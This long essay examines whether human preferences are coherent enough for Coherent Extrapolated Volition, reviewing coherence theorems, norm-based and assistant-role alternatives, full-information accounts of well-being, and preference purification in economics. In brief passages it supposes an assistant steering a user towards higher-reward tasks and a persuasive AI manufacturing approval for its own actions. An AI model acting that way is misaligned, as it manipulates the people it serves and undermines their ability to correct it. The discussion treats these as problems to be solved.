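Grace also guesses where such changes lead. If a creature doesn't mind whether it buys a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls, it is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to develop a passion for riding dolphins. If people reflect in the same way, Clara's reformed values would resemble her present ones, contrary to what the critic expects. But Grace offers this only as an initially plausible hypothesis, and says nobody knows how strong the pressure towards coherence is. It has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. People still choose between certain gambles in ways that no consistent scoring of the outcomes can explain.

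In a footnote, Grace doubts whether an incoherent creature should want to reform by its own standards. Suppose Clara thinks an apple is worth exactly $1 and also exactly $2. She will swap $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1. She ends up a dollar poorer, though each swap was fair by one of her own valuations. She has a reason to reform if she judges the result by her wish for more money, but not if she judges it by her view of apples. Most people would surely judge it by the money, and Grace thinks incoherent creatures often do want to reform in practice. But the case for reform then depends on what they happen to want, not on their incoherence alone, and Clara would still have to decide what an apple is worth.

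In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) disputes the mathematics often cited for such arguments. AI researchers have claimed that theorems prove that an agent must either act as if it maximised expected utility (its average score weighted by probability) or risk choosing a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some alternative in one respect and better in none. Thornley finds that none of the theorems they cite proves this.

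The best-known of them, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions. It doesn't concern dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes that the agent's preferences already meet two of the four conditions. One of these is completeness, which requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

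Thornley uses a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album to show how completeness can fail. Suppose Clara prefers neither. If she were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. But she may still have no preference between the album and the egg with a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. Many hard choices between careers, friends or ways of life seem to involve such gaps.

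A gap can expose Clara to a loss. She might trade the egg and a dollar for the album, since she has no preference between them, and then trade the album for the egg alone, which leaves her a dollar poorer. But her preferences don't require the second trade, and she can avoid the loss by never choosing an option that she disprefers to one she has already turned down. Under this policy, she refuses the egg alone because she has already turned down the egg with a dollar, and she keeps the album. Thornley shows that if Clara's definite preferences are transitive, and she knows which trades are coming and plans ahead, the policy never makes her act against a preference.

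Gustafsson, whose book defends completeness with a money pump, objected that the policy gives Clara no good reason for her second choice. The egg with a dollar is no longer available by then, so it shouldn't matter that she turned it down. Thornley replied that he was asking how advanced artificial agents will behave, not what rationality requires. Both questions are relevant to CEV, because the AI has to predict what Clara would do after reflecting, and Gustafsson's argument is one of those she might hear.

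Another critic of Thornley's post accepted that completeness was open to challenge but thought it quite reasonable, and objected to the title because the theorems are real and do bear on coherence. *Let's look for coherence theorems* gives a more precise version of the underlying claim, that only agents who maximise expected utility avoid dominated strategies, and sets out to prove it false in general. The incentive that Grace describes doesn't depend on this claim, since an agent that is losing money still has a reason to change. But her creature with the red balls could keep its range of prices. If it bought a red ball for fifteen blue balls, it would only need to refuse to sell it for ten.

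The money pump is therefore a stronger argument against cyclic preferences than against incomplete ones. The pizza eater has a preference between every pair of toppings, so Thornley's policy would make them refuse a slice that they prefer to the one they hold. Clara could follow the policy without refusing anything she prefers to what she has.

Filling gaps arbitrarily can even make her less coherent. She prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone. Suppose that, when pressed to decide, she picks the album over the egg with a dollar one day and the egg alone over the album another day. Her preferences now form a cycle, which they didn't before. A commenter on Thornley's post argued that filling every gap carefully might take a hundred times as much thought, and that filling them carelessly risks creating cycles like this one.

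Thornley's argument both helps and harms the defence. If a wiser Clara could reasonably leave some comparisons open, an AI that leaves them open is respecting her values rather than failing to find them. But defenders then cannot use the threat of losing money to show that reflection would lead her to a complete ranking of possible futures.

### A random draw from good reflections

The LessWrong contributor orthonormal accepts that extrapolation may have many different results and thinks this is tolerable. In orthonormal's example, an AI runs 1,000 simulated copies of Paul Christiano. The copies live together comfortably, never die, and discuss what the AI should do with the universe. Once a large supermajority favours a workable plan, the AI carries it out. The plan may include handing further decisions to other groups.

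Orthonormal admits that this description leaves out a great deal, and that small differences in the set-up could send the AI towards quite different futures. But orthonormal would still consider a randomly chosen set-up of this kind, honestly carried out, a pretty good outcome. Even if CEV has many answers, paperclips may still be a worse answer than others. Yudkowsky took a similar view in 2004. He wrote that different starting procedures might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard, and that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window might determine which. He would not mind as long as people ended up somewhere nice to live.

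Under this reply, CEV no longer needs the paths of reflection to converge, but it does need nearly all of them to end well. If 10% of the possible outcomes are terrible, a random draw has a 10% chance of producing one. The Last Judge could reduce this danger. If the judge rejected nine in ten of the terrible outcomes and wrongly rejected two in ten of the good ones, about 1.4% of the outcomes that passed would be terrible. Yudkowsky recognises that wrong rejections are likely. He notes that many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

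Who decides what counts as ending well also matters. Clara today might score every likely outcome between 70 and 90 out of 100, because people in all of them are free, healthy and fond of one another. After long reflection, the different Claras might each give their own world 100 and everyone else's 10. The random draw would then sacrifice little by present standards, but most of the reflected Claras would lose nearly everything by theirs. Defenders could use present standards to rule out bad outcomes and reflected ones only to choose among the rest. Yudkowsky's rule that distance weakens a wish already does this in part, but it limits how far reflection can correct the present Clara.

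The draw is also random only among procedures that someone has chosen. Readers who like orthonormal's example presumably trust Christiano, but a thousand copies of a fanatic might reach a supermajority even sooner.

### Having an output and having a coherent one

The defender in the 2024 discussion challenged the critic to hand over all the money in their bank account. The defender argued that someone with no coherent preferences shouldn't mind, and that if the critic did mind, CEV had at least some coherence to work with. The critic thought this was unfair. They agreed that they wanted to keep their money, but said this was their present self's preference and that a clever enough opponent could probably still money-pump them.

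The defender then argued, more convincingly, that CEV's result should be at least as coherent as the critic already was. The critic presumably thought that some of their preferences would survive reflection better than others, and that some ways of reflecting were better than others. CEV applies the critic's judgments about how to reflect to their judgments about which preferences would survive. A person who feared that reflection would leave them wanting nothing could rule out that outcome at the start.

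The critic agreed that extrapolation would always produce some set of wants, whenever the AI stopped it, but said the coherent set "might very well be empty" and would probably be very small. Suppose three simulated Claras each end up with ten compatible wishes. An AI that acts only on wishes shared by all three might have one thing to do, or nothing, even though each Clara has ten wishes. The defender's claim that a person after reflection is at least as coherent as the present one concerns a single list, and the example of the egg and the album shows that reflection can introduce a cycle even there.

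The bank account example suggests that the possible outcomes of a person's reflection have at least a little in common. Nearly every version of the critic, after a short reflection, would refuse to give away everything they own for nothing. But that preference gives an AI little guidance about how to design a civilisation. Neither side produced evidence about what long reflections would have in common.

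Wei Dai had suggested twelve years earlier that the set of solutions may be empty. He was writing about what happens when people discover that the world doesn't contain the things their values refer to, or contains them in a different form. A LessWrong commenter gives the example of someone who likes the feeling of heat in their mouth without knowing that temperature or spice can cause it. On learning this, they might value temperature, spice, both or neither. All four choices are consistent, and the original liking doesn't determine which to make.

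So there seem to be too many answers here rather than none. Dai argues that many people dislike moral arbitrariness and would accept only a principled way of translating their old values into new ones. Evolution put human ideas about the world together haphazardly, so there may be no such method. If there isn't one, a person who rejected every arbitrary choice would have many consistent sets of values available but could accept none of them. Orthonormal's random draw would satisfy someone who doesn't mind some luck, but not someone who has the aversion Dai describes. Which group Clara belongs to depends partly on her own meta-preferences.

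Yudkowsky accepts in principle that extrapolation may leave nothing coherent. But another LessWrong commenter thought this was a problem for his account of the word "right". If a typical person's moral reasoning doesn't extrapolate to anything coherent, the word would refer to nothing, and the commenter thought it should still mean something in that case. An AI that found nothing coherent could shut down, but people would still have to decide how to live.

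### Whether every alternative needs reflection too

The defender's last argument was that CEV has no real competitor. People want many conflicting things and need some way to choose between them, and the defender knew of almost no other way than to learn more, think harder and judge the result by their own standards. An AI that only follows instructions doesn't solve this problem, because people still have to decide what to tell it.

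The critic called this an appeal to consequences. It would be unfortunate if CEV made no sense and nothing could replace it, but that is no evidence that it makes sense. The argument left out possibilities such as Dai's empty set. The critic had made the same complaint when the defender said that the critic's view would "collapse into nothingness", but there the defender was claiming that the view implied a contradiction, because the critic plainly had preferences and would not want to lose them. That is a legitimate way to argue, though it works only against a critic who says that people have no coherent preferences at all.

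The complaint does succeed against the claim that there is no alternative. That claim gives a reason to reflect, but it doesn't show that reflection has a definite result. A person choosing a career has to think about it even if no career is best, and can choose sensibly without believing that a perfect version of themselves would always pick the same one.

That person can also change careers. Ordinary reflection happens in small steps, and people live with the results of one step before taking the next. Under CEV, an AI would predict where many steps would lead and then act on the prediction, perhaps for everyone. Yudkowsky's preference for vetoes, open options and emergency aid reduces this difference because it leaves more of the later steps to people. The more an AI does based on its prediction, the less its actions can be justified by the fact that everyone has to reflect somehow.

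## The view that the target should be replaced

Some researchers conclude that, instead of aiming at an extrapolated volition, AI should follow a community's norms, perform a social role well, or respect standards that do not depend on anyone's preferences. These targets require less consistency from each person than CEV does, but people still need a way to tell when a target should change.

### Norms in place of values

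Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, want AI to behave appropriately, meaning in a way that suits its situation. They argue that norms determine what is appropriate among strangers. A norm exists when people across a large group habitually approve of some behaviour or disapprove of its opposite.

One of their examples is a cleaning robot that should throw away stray candy wrappers but put aside stray phones. Safety researchers once expected this to be difficult, because the designer would have to write the distinction into the robot's goal. Leibo and colleagues point out that a robot built on a language model already knows that a phone probably belongs to someone, so its owner can just tell it to act as a human janitor would. Following that instruction requires knowing what people expect of janitors,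 but not what they would want after years of reflection.

Norms can be clear even when individuals are inconsistent. Suppose 1,000 people hear the same rude remark every day, and each objects to it on a random 70% of days. None of them has a steady opinion, but the number who object will nearly always be between 650 and 750, so an AI can safely learn to avoid the remark. This works only if people's reactions vary independently. If a single news story could change them all at once, the norm would be unstable too.

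A year later, the same group applied the idea to CEV in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025). They say that much work on alignment rests on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would eventually agree on what is true and good. They cite CEV as an example. They reject the axiom, and instead of asking how to align AI with human values, they ask "How can we live together?"

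The charge doesn't quite fit CEV, because Yudkowsky told the AI to act only where people's wishes converge and accepted that they might not. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that careful versions of CEV treat uncertainty as a reason for caution. They still object that CEV gives the wishes of idealised people priority over those of actual people, and treats actual disagreement as an error to remove. They also cite evidence that some disagreements survive more education, information and time to think. But that evidence comes from people with ordinary amounts of all three, so it doesn't show whether those disagreements would survive the far greater improvements in CEV.

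In their alternative, a comedy-writing assistant might offer a mildly offensive joke that a technical-support assistant should never make. Each system would need information about its setting. The community using a system would shape its rules within wider social limits, and the system would keep adjusting as people approved or objected. Users, developers, platforms and regulators would share authority over it. Clara may enjoy such jokes at a comedy club and complain about them at work, and the AI would not have to reconcile these reactions in one ranking of her preferences.

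Communities sometimes make claims on one another, as when a religious baker refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. The two sides share no norm that settles the matter. Leibo and colleagues would leave such disputes to courts, legislatures and negotiation, because people often accept a ruling they dislike if they think the process was legitimate. An AI taking the bakery's orders would then follow the ruling, without having to predict what the baker and the couple might agree on after decades of thought.

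### Helping someone whose preferences are unsettled

Norms help Clara less when she faces a personal choice that society leaves to her. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people often construct their preferences when they have to choose. In their model, a person evaluates the options by several distinct values, weighs those values against one another where possible, and then decides. Sometimes the weighing fails because the values are incommensurable, meaning that the person has no common scale for them.

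Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Suppose Clara rates staying 9 for freedom and 2 for security, and moving the reverse. If *w* is the weight of freedom and 1 − *w* the weight of security, staying scores 2 + 7*w* and moving scores 9 − 7*w*, so staying scores higher only if *w* is above 0.5. A utility function needs a value for *w*, but Clara may not have one.

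Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align a general-purpose assistant with the ideal of a good assistant rather than with the user's preferences. Such an assistant would help Clara understand her options without pretending to know which is better. It could still help her narrow them. If it found a third country that scored 9 for freedom and 4 for security, Clara could rule out staying, unless security counted for nothing. She would still have to choose between the third country and the secure one.

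Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an AI can sometimes serve what a person would prefer with more information, which is how Yudkowsky treats Fred and the boxes. But this doesn't help when a person's values change for other reasons. Someone who has lived for years without political freedom may stop wanting it, and the later preference need not be better informed than the earlier one. They think a good assistant should allow values to change in acceptable ways and avoid manipulating them, but they admit that it isn't obvious how to tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

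They also say that an assistant might dissuade an angry user from acting against their "better nature" by harming someone. To do this, the assistant has to decide which of the user's conflicting motives is the better one, as Yudkowsky's AI did when Fred wanted to kill Steve. A separate rule against harming others would let it avoid that decision, but the rule would not help with a user who wanted to resign from a good job in a rage.

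An assistant with complete preferences of its own could also influence Clara's. Suppose its designers reward it with 10 points for organising her calendar and 4 for having a difficult conversation with her about emigrating. If it tries to maximise its total, it has a reason to steer her towards the calendar. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest an assistant that tries to do each task well but has no preference about which tasks Clara gives it. They say it is still unclear how to build this at scale.

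*Positive Alignment* aims to help people flourish, so it gives the AI a more active role. It compares the AI to a doctor or lawyer, whose clients want expert knowledge but make the final choice themselves. Users may authorise a system to hold them to their higher-order goals, but it may not impose its own. Suppose Clara asks a tutor to make her work through statistics problems, then demands the answers the next evening. A tutor that served only her latest request would give them to her, while one she had authorised to hold her to her goal would first remind her of it.

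This relies on something close to a meta-preference. Clara's goal of learning statistics must be settled enough to outrank her wish for the answers, but her goals need not form a complete ranking or lead to one final idea of a good life. *Positive Alignment* describes good outcomes as several attractors, or stable patterns of behaviour that suit different circumstances. Marcello's worry about several basins of attraction is therefore less of a problem here than for CEV.

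Higher-order goals can conflict too. Clara may want to become more disciplined and less hard on herself. *Positive Alignment* combines theories that define a good life by happiness, by satisfied desires, by goods such as friendship and knowledge, and by the exercise of virtues. In the emigration case, Clara might be happier in the secure country but show more courage by staying. An AI can recognise both considerations without knowing how to weigh them, so the choice goes back to her.

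### Standards from outside a person's preferences

Both approaches leave much to communities or users, whose preferences may be bad. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) argues that even coherent and widely accepted preferences can damage a society. In a survey it cites, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe on duty is never justifiable. The others did not necessarily approve of bribery, but an AI that followed local custom might still help someone arrange a bribe.

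Kazeev and Phan want every AI to meet a "floor" of four standards, whatever its users prefer: competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Competence means solving the user's actual problem, and the other three limit how the AI may do so. It would refuse to arrange a bribe even where bribes are normal. Communities could still adapt its language and manners, and its advice on questions where reasonable values differ, such as how much to rely on one's family in old age.

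The limits are constraints, so an AI cannot trade them for better results. Suppose an honest sales pitch wins 6 customers in 100, and one with an invented testimonial wins 9. If the AI subtracted 2 from its score for dishonesty, it would still prefer the invented testimonial, which would score 7 to the honest pitch's 6. Under a constraint, the AI must reject the testimonial no matter how many customers it would win. The same rule forbids kind lies, such as exaggerating a runner's progress to keep her training for a marathon. Kazeev and Phan do allow the AI to write a persuasive pitch, because users would abandon an assistant that scolded them for requesting one.

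The three constraints don't depend on Clara's preferences, so her inconsistencies don't affect them. They affect competence, however, because the user's goal determines what counts as success. If Clara cannot weigh freedom against security, an accurate, honest and lawful assistant still has no basis for choosing which country to recommend. Kazeev and Phan would have the assistant set out the reasonable views. The floor therefore avoids the problem of incoherence mainly by leaving such questions open.

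The post *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* looks for a standard in the science of where preferences come from. Its author defines human values as the evolved adaptations that shape which outcomes people prefer. This definition also provides a theory of how people err, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an AI cannot get from behaviour and simplicity alone. For example, a taste for sugar and fat suited our ancestors but can now lead to diabetes and heart attacks. The author admits that much of the field still consists of plausible but untested stories, and expects AI to do most of the remaining research.

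The author thinks evolved moral intuitions provide only an approximate partial ordering of possible futures, settling some comparisons and leaving others open. Suppose there are ten possible futures, and our shared intuitions establish only that human extinction is the worst. The other nine can still be ranked in 362,880 ways. The author accepts that many rankings would fit our intuitions, and regards the choice among them as a matter of design.

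A partial ordering can have gaps but not cycles like the pizza eater's, so the proposal assumes that evolution left no such cycles in people's shared intuitions. A commenter objected that evolved values conflict and include a drive for dominance. The author replied that the definition covers only the values that most people share. This reply deals with disagreements between people, but the definition would still include a conflict that nearly everyone has within themselves.

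### Who revises the replacement

A defender of CEV can reply that norms, roles and floors need revision too. Some existing norms are unjust, and old rules don't cover all the questions raised by new technology. Someone has to judge whether a proposed change would be an improvement, and a natural test is whether people would accept it if they knew more and had thought about it longer. That test uses idealised preferences, as CEV does. This reply is more specific than the general claim that CEV has no alternative, because it can be put to each proposal in turn.

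*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* proposes limiting the use of CEV, not replacing it. Evolutionary psychology can explain why people crave sugar in an environment where it harms them, but not whether an AI should serve the craving or correct it. The paper concludes that "we may still have to do something rather CEV-like" in such cases. The AI would discuss with people what they would want under CEV's conditions if they were also better adapted to their environment. The paper proposes extrapolating only a certain distance, without waiting to see whether the process converges.

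Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly answer this by proposing that the people affected negotiate the standards for each kind of AI. But they bring back idealised preferences to explain what makes a standard acceptable. In one example, most users say they would enjoy an AI that could write copyrighted stories, but copyright holders get a veto. One possible justification is that everyone would prefer this policy on reflection, once they understood its benefits and drawbacks. Where people have not actually agreed, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms that they would hypothetically agree on. This is much less ambitious than CEV, because it requires a prediction about only one rule for one kind of system. They also offer a justification for the veto that requires no prediction, which is that mutual respect requires people to take claims of ownership seriously.

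Under Kazeev and Phan's proposal, designers can correct an AI's inaccurate forecasts by comparing them with events, without asking what anyone would prefer on reflection. That comparison cannot establish that accuracy should take priority over comfort. Kazeev and Phan defend the floor, their set of non-negotiable standards, as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want, which is an appeal to idealised preferences. They also want AI to learn what people would prefer if they had accurate information about consequences, much as Yudkowsky's "knew more" requires. They would publish each version of the floor and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. But if the standards are as non-negotiable as they say, it is unclear what a community that rejected one could achieve by challenging it.

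*Positive Alignment* can answer that Clara should revise her goals herself. If she decides that statistics is not worth the effort, she can withdraw the tutor's authority, and nobody has to predict what she would have concluded after fifty years. This is a good answer for a tutor she uses for a few months, but it is weaker for a system that guides her for decades, because by then the system will have influenced the goals she judges it by.

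Leibo and colleagues give the most complete answer, denying that revision needs an idealised judge. They argue that people often follow useful customs without knowing why they work, and cannot reliably tell important rules from silly ones. Societies therefore improve their norms largely through trial and error, negotiation, and everyday approval and disapproval. Actual people make the changes and can undo them if they turn out badly.

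This answer works only while people can still object effectively. A persuasive enough AI could win approval for whatever it did, and the approval would show only how persuasive it was. Leibo and colleagues respond that societies should spread power widely and design feedback that grows stronger when someone tries to manipulate it. They describe what such feedback should achieve but not how to build it. Yudkowsky designed CEV for an AI powerful enough to reshape the world, whereas their proposal depends largely on preventing any AI or group from becoming that powerful.

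Their standard for a good change is also incomplete. They want norms that let people live together without destructive conflict, but a society can be peaceful because one group is too weak to resist. They recognise that coercion can keep a society stable, and cite Americans who obeyed desegregation laws they disliked because the federal government enforced them. Desegregation provoked fierce conflict, yet most people now consider it a great improvement. If avoiding conflict is the only standard, Leibo and colleagues would have to show that continued segregation would have led to something worse. They could say instead that segregation's supporters would have rejected it if they had understood it better, but that would bring back idealised preferences. Or they could condemn segregation by the norms they hold today. This fits their view that morality is a human invention, and it requires no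 extrapolation, but it gives them no independent way to check whether today's norms are better than the ones they replaced.

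## Whether idealising someone requires a rational agent already inside them

CEV and several of the targets proposed in its place rely on what people would prefer in better conditions. Moral philosophers used such preferences long before 2004 to explain what makes a person's life go well, and economists now use them to judge policies. Critics in both fields ask where the improved preferences come from. If each person has an inner rational agent, a consistent chooser beneath their errors, idealising the person only means removing the errors. Otherwise, whoever does the idealising may be inventing preferences and attributing them to the person.

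### What a fully informed person would want

People can get what they want and be no better off. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. People can also lack a desire for something they would love, such as a fruit they have never tasted. Many philosophers have therefore tied a person's good to informed desires. On a full-information account, something is good for a person because they would want it if they knew all the relevant facts, including what living through each option would be like. Sobel traces the idea to John Stuart Mill and counts Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton among its supporters.

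Brandt asked which desires would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the facts. Railton asked instead what a person's fully informed self would advise. As Shemmer (2011) puts it in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, something is good for me if my fully informed self, thinking about my situation, would want me to want it. This avoids the mistake of assuming that whatever the informed self wants for himself is good for the actual person. A fully informed Fred has no use for a map because he already knows the way, but he would want the actual Fred to carry one.

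The philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks desires make things good should care whether those desires are informed. He compares idealising a person to repairing a watch. We change the battery because the correct time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, there would be nothing to repair. Enoch suspects that people who idealise desires are likewise trying to track a good that exists independently of desire.

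Sobel replies that an informed desire is a response to the option itself, not to a false picture of it. Someone testing which ice cream a person likes best would vary the order and have them clear their palate between flavours. These precautions don't assume that one flavour is best regardless of whether anyone likes it. The reply works well for ice cream because the same person tastes every flavour and hardly changes between spoonfuls, but a person who tried out whole lives would change a great deal from one to the next.

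### One judge for many lives

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the full-information approach unworkable. To compare two lives, a person has to know what each is like to live, and some of that knowledge comes only from living them. But living one life changes how the others appear, so there may be no single standpoint from which a person can know what all of them are like.

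Suppose Clara could enter a convent at eighteen or travel the world as a trader. To a nun who has known little else, the convent's rules seem natural and its quiet seems full. A Clara who had also been a trader might find the convent dull or a relief, but her knowledge of trade would keep her from experiencing it as the nun does. More intelligence would not help, because seeing the convent that way requires not having had certain experiences.

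Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's view that full information removes limitations that "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". People love particular places and friends partly because they have known only a few. Rosati (1995) asks whether we can evaluate our options only from within the lives they offer us. It seems that only an evaluation from outside those lives could tell us what is really good for us, but it is hard to say whose evaluation that would be.

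The objection is much weaker against partial information. A nurse who becomes a teacher at forty can compare the two jobs sensibly, even though teaching has changed how she remembers nursing. Knowing more about an option can improve a choice even if nobody could know everything about all the options at once. Sobel's 1994 argument is therefore compatible with his later defence of informed desires.

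### Living each life and forgetting it

One proposal is meant to keep the lives apart. Clara lives as a nun, forgets it, lives as a trader, forgets that, and so on until she has lived every life open to her. She then gets all her memories back and decides which life she prefers. Because she enters each life with no memory of the others, they don't distort her experience of it.

The same problem arises again when Clara compares the lives from memory. She remembers having the nun's settled faith but no longer has it, and remembering it doesn't make her certain again. She also remembers the trader's reasons for finding that faith absurd.

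The proposal also doesn't specify who does the remembering. If Clara gets her memories back with the temperament she had at the start, she judges the nun's life as an unusually well-informed outsider. If the lives have changed her temperament, her verdict depends on how those changes combine. She would also need room for 70,000 years of memories, from a thousand lives of seventy years each. Someone would have to enlarge her brain, which raises Ngo's question about where to put the extra neurons.

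Clara could instead rate each life at its end, before she forgets it, so that nobody has to remember all the lives at once. Suppose the nun gives her life 9 out of 10 and the trader gives hers 8. These scores show that the nun's life was better only if both women use the scale in the same way. A nun whose faith teaches gratitude might give 9 to a life that the trader would have given 5.

Sampling could still settle some comparisons. If the nun, the trader and the original Clara would all choose either life over thirty years in prison, it hardly matters which of them judges. But a full-information account needs a verdict on every pair of lives, and forgetting does not produce all of those verdicts.

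### Whose judgement counts

Even if one person could take in every life, Clara might have no reason to obey that person. Rosati argues that the actual person may not recognise the fully informed person's judgements as authoritative. Loeb (1995) thinks the informed counterpart would be so different that it is hard to see how even their wishes for the actual person could determine that person's good. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* argues that desire-based accounts appeal to us because they judge a life by the person's own goals, and that this appeal fades if the goals belong to a stranger.

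But an idealised self can differ from the actual person and still have authority. A fifteen-year-old may sensibly defer to what she will think at thirty, even though she can't yet see why she will care about pensions, because she has some reason to expect that she will learn something in between. For the fully informed Clara to have the same authority, the changes that produced her must also be improvements, and this is much harder to establish when the changes are so large that the actual Clara could not follow them.

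Shemmer restricts what the informed self may recommend. It cannot want Clara to have a desire that would be irrational for her, and there must be a particular way she could rationally acquire that desire. Its advice is therefore limited to what it could reliably convey to her. This resembles Yudkowsky's short distance, at which a person would readily agree after an explanation. Shemmer's restriction protects Clara from being judged by someone alien to her but, like short distance, it excludes conclusions that she could reach only by becoming someone else.

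### Carlsmith on idealised values

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined the view that something is valuable relative to a person because an idealised version of that person would value it. This view, which is close to the full-information accounts, had been roughly his best guess about the nature of value, but he came to doubt that it could supply an authoritative standard.

He begins with an imaginary robot that has the instruction to maximise paperclips written in a special slot. A person with an inner rational agent would be like this robot. The robot's designers could make it far more intelligent without changing the slot, and they would not need to idealise it to learn what it values, since they could read the slot. People have no such slot, because their beliefs, values and habits of thought are tangled together. An idealising procedure therefore cannot simply preserve a person's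 values while improving the rest, and has to produce the values that would have been in the slot.

Carlsmith imagines meeting a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with intricate machines that bounce light around, for reasons Carlsmith cannot grasp, and it calls the alternative, a world of happy puppies, a terrible mistake. Carlsmith would have agreed if his own mind had been enlarged in the same way, but that doesn't tell him whether the enlargement would have given him insight or replaced him. He raises the same doubt about a novel that contains no false statements and regularly turns altruists into egoists. Its readers believe it opened their eyes, but people who haven't read it may see it as brainwashing.

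Some rule must separate the good procedures from the bad ones, and Carlsmith considers three possible sources for it. One is the facts alone, so that the best procedure is whichever gives a person full information. But if people cannot work out which of two ultimate goals to prefer from what they know now, they may not be able to with full information either. They could also end up with different values depending on the order in which they learn things.

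Another option is to rely on the person's present attitudes about how to reflect, but these can conflict as much as any other attitudes, and it is unclear why they should have the last word. Carlsmith describes a woman who wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't want this. Both are desires, and he asks why the one about the other should win. The same question applies to Yudkowsky's story about Fred and Steve, in which Fred's hope to outgrow his hatred settles the matter. Nearly everyone will side with the hope, but many will do so because they think hatred is bad, not because the hope is a meta-preference. Someone raised in a harsh creed might wish to be rid of their compassion, and far fewer people would side with that wish.

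The remaining possibility is to ask which procedure the person would choose after being idealised, but this is circular because idealising them already requires a procedure. It is like telling a group that cannot agree on a voting system to adopt whichever one the best voting system would select. Requiring the idealised person to approve of the procedure hardly helps, since a person brainwashed into loving paperclips would approve of the brainwashing. Yudkowsky's stepwise method avoids this circularity only by relying on the person's present attitudes, including the conflicts among them.

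Carlsmith finds no natural place to stop checking an idealised judgement. If ten copies of him thinking for a thousand years would judge well, a hundred copies thinking for a billion years seem likely to judge better, and another group could always check their work.

Carlsmith's last worry is that this view makes people too passive. Imagine someone who has full information and asks what she should do. On this view, she should do whatever she would do with full information. She already has it, so this gives her no guidance, and she has to make up her mind. He concludes that people partly create their values by choosing, at every stage and not just the last. He thinks they could reject an idealised self even if every procedure led to the same one.

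Carlsmith still finds idealisation useful. It exposes practical mistakes, such as caring for a puppy that is really an unfeeling machine. Idealised selves can also serve as advisers, whom the actual person should trust more or less depending on how they came about. Even if these selves disagree about a great deal, hardly any would devote their lives to eating bricks, and that is a good reason for the actual person not to.

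An AI could still predict which values Clara would create. But if her choice is what gives those values their authority, they have none until she makes it, and an AI that acts on a correct prediction is acting on a decision she has not made.

### Purified preferences in economics

Economists usually judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, and they assume that these preferences are consistent and unaffected by irrelevant circumstances. Experiments suggest otherwise. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) examine a common response, which is to treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. They call this preference purification, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman.

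The best-known example is a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever food is displayed most prominently. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argue that the cafeteria's director has to put something at the front, and may as well arrange the counter to make customers better off by their own judgement. They describe bad decisions as ones that people would not have made with full attention, "complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities, and complete self-control". The last three conditions are close to those in CEV.

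Purification can be quite mechanical. Infante and colleagues describe a method for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. An economist fits a psychological model to the answers. One number in the model represents how much more heavily the patient weighs losses than gains, and the economist resets it to the value a perfectly rational chooser would have.

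Suppose the patient would refuse an operation that has an even chance of adding six healthy years or taking away four, and the fitted model counts each lost year twice. The operation scores 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 8 = −1, which explains the refusal. With losses and gains weighted equally, it scores 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = +1, so the doctor operates. This serves the patient only if the extra weight on losses was an error rather than a real dread of losing years. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, much as a person's behaviour fits opposite accounts of their values in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

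Infante and colleagues argue that purification makes sense only if people consist of a rational agent inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences, and the shell distorts them through inattention, poor calculation and weak will. They find no support for this picture in psychology. They draw on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's point that rational choices need a psychological explanation as much as irrational ones do. The model explains mistakes psychologically but does not explain how the inner agent reasons.

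Infante and colleagues argue against identifying the inner agent with what psychologists call System 2, the slow and reflective part of thinking, and the shell with System 1, which is fast and automatic. System 1 is much older in evolution, so it must once have produced reasonably successful behaviour without help. System 2 came later and seems mainly to assist when System 1 runs into difficulty, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to form consistent preferences by itself.

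### SuperReasoner in the cafeteria

Infante and colleagues' most important argument does not depend on psychology. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all the information in any publication or database. He is otherwise like an ordinary customer who takes whichever of the cake or the fruit is at the front of the display. They ask whether the display would still influence him.

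Suppose a perfect reasoner is choosing between fruit and cake at a counter. He knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. Knowing this doesn't settle how to weigh health against enjoyment, and there may be no further fact about him that does. He still feels drawn to whichever food is at the front. If neither is better for him overall, he breaks no rule of good reasoning by following that feeling, so he could choose cake at a counter with cake at the front and fruit at a counter with fruit at the front.

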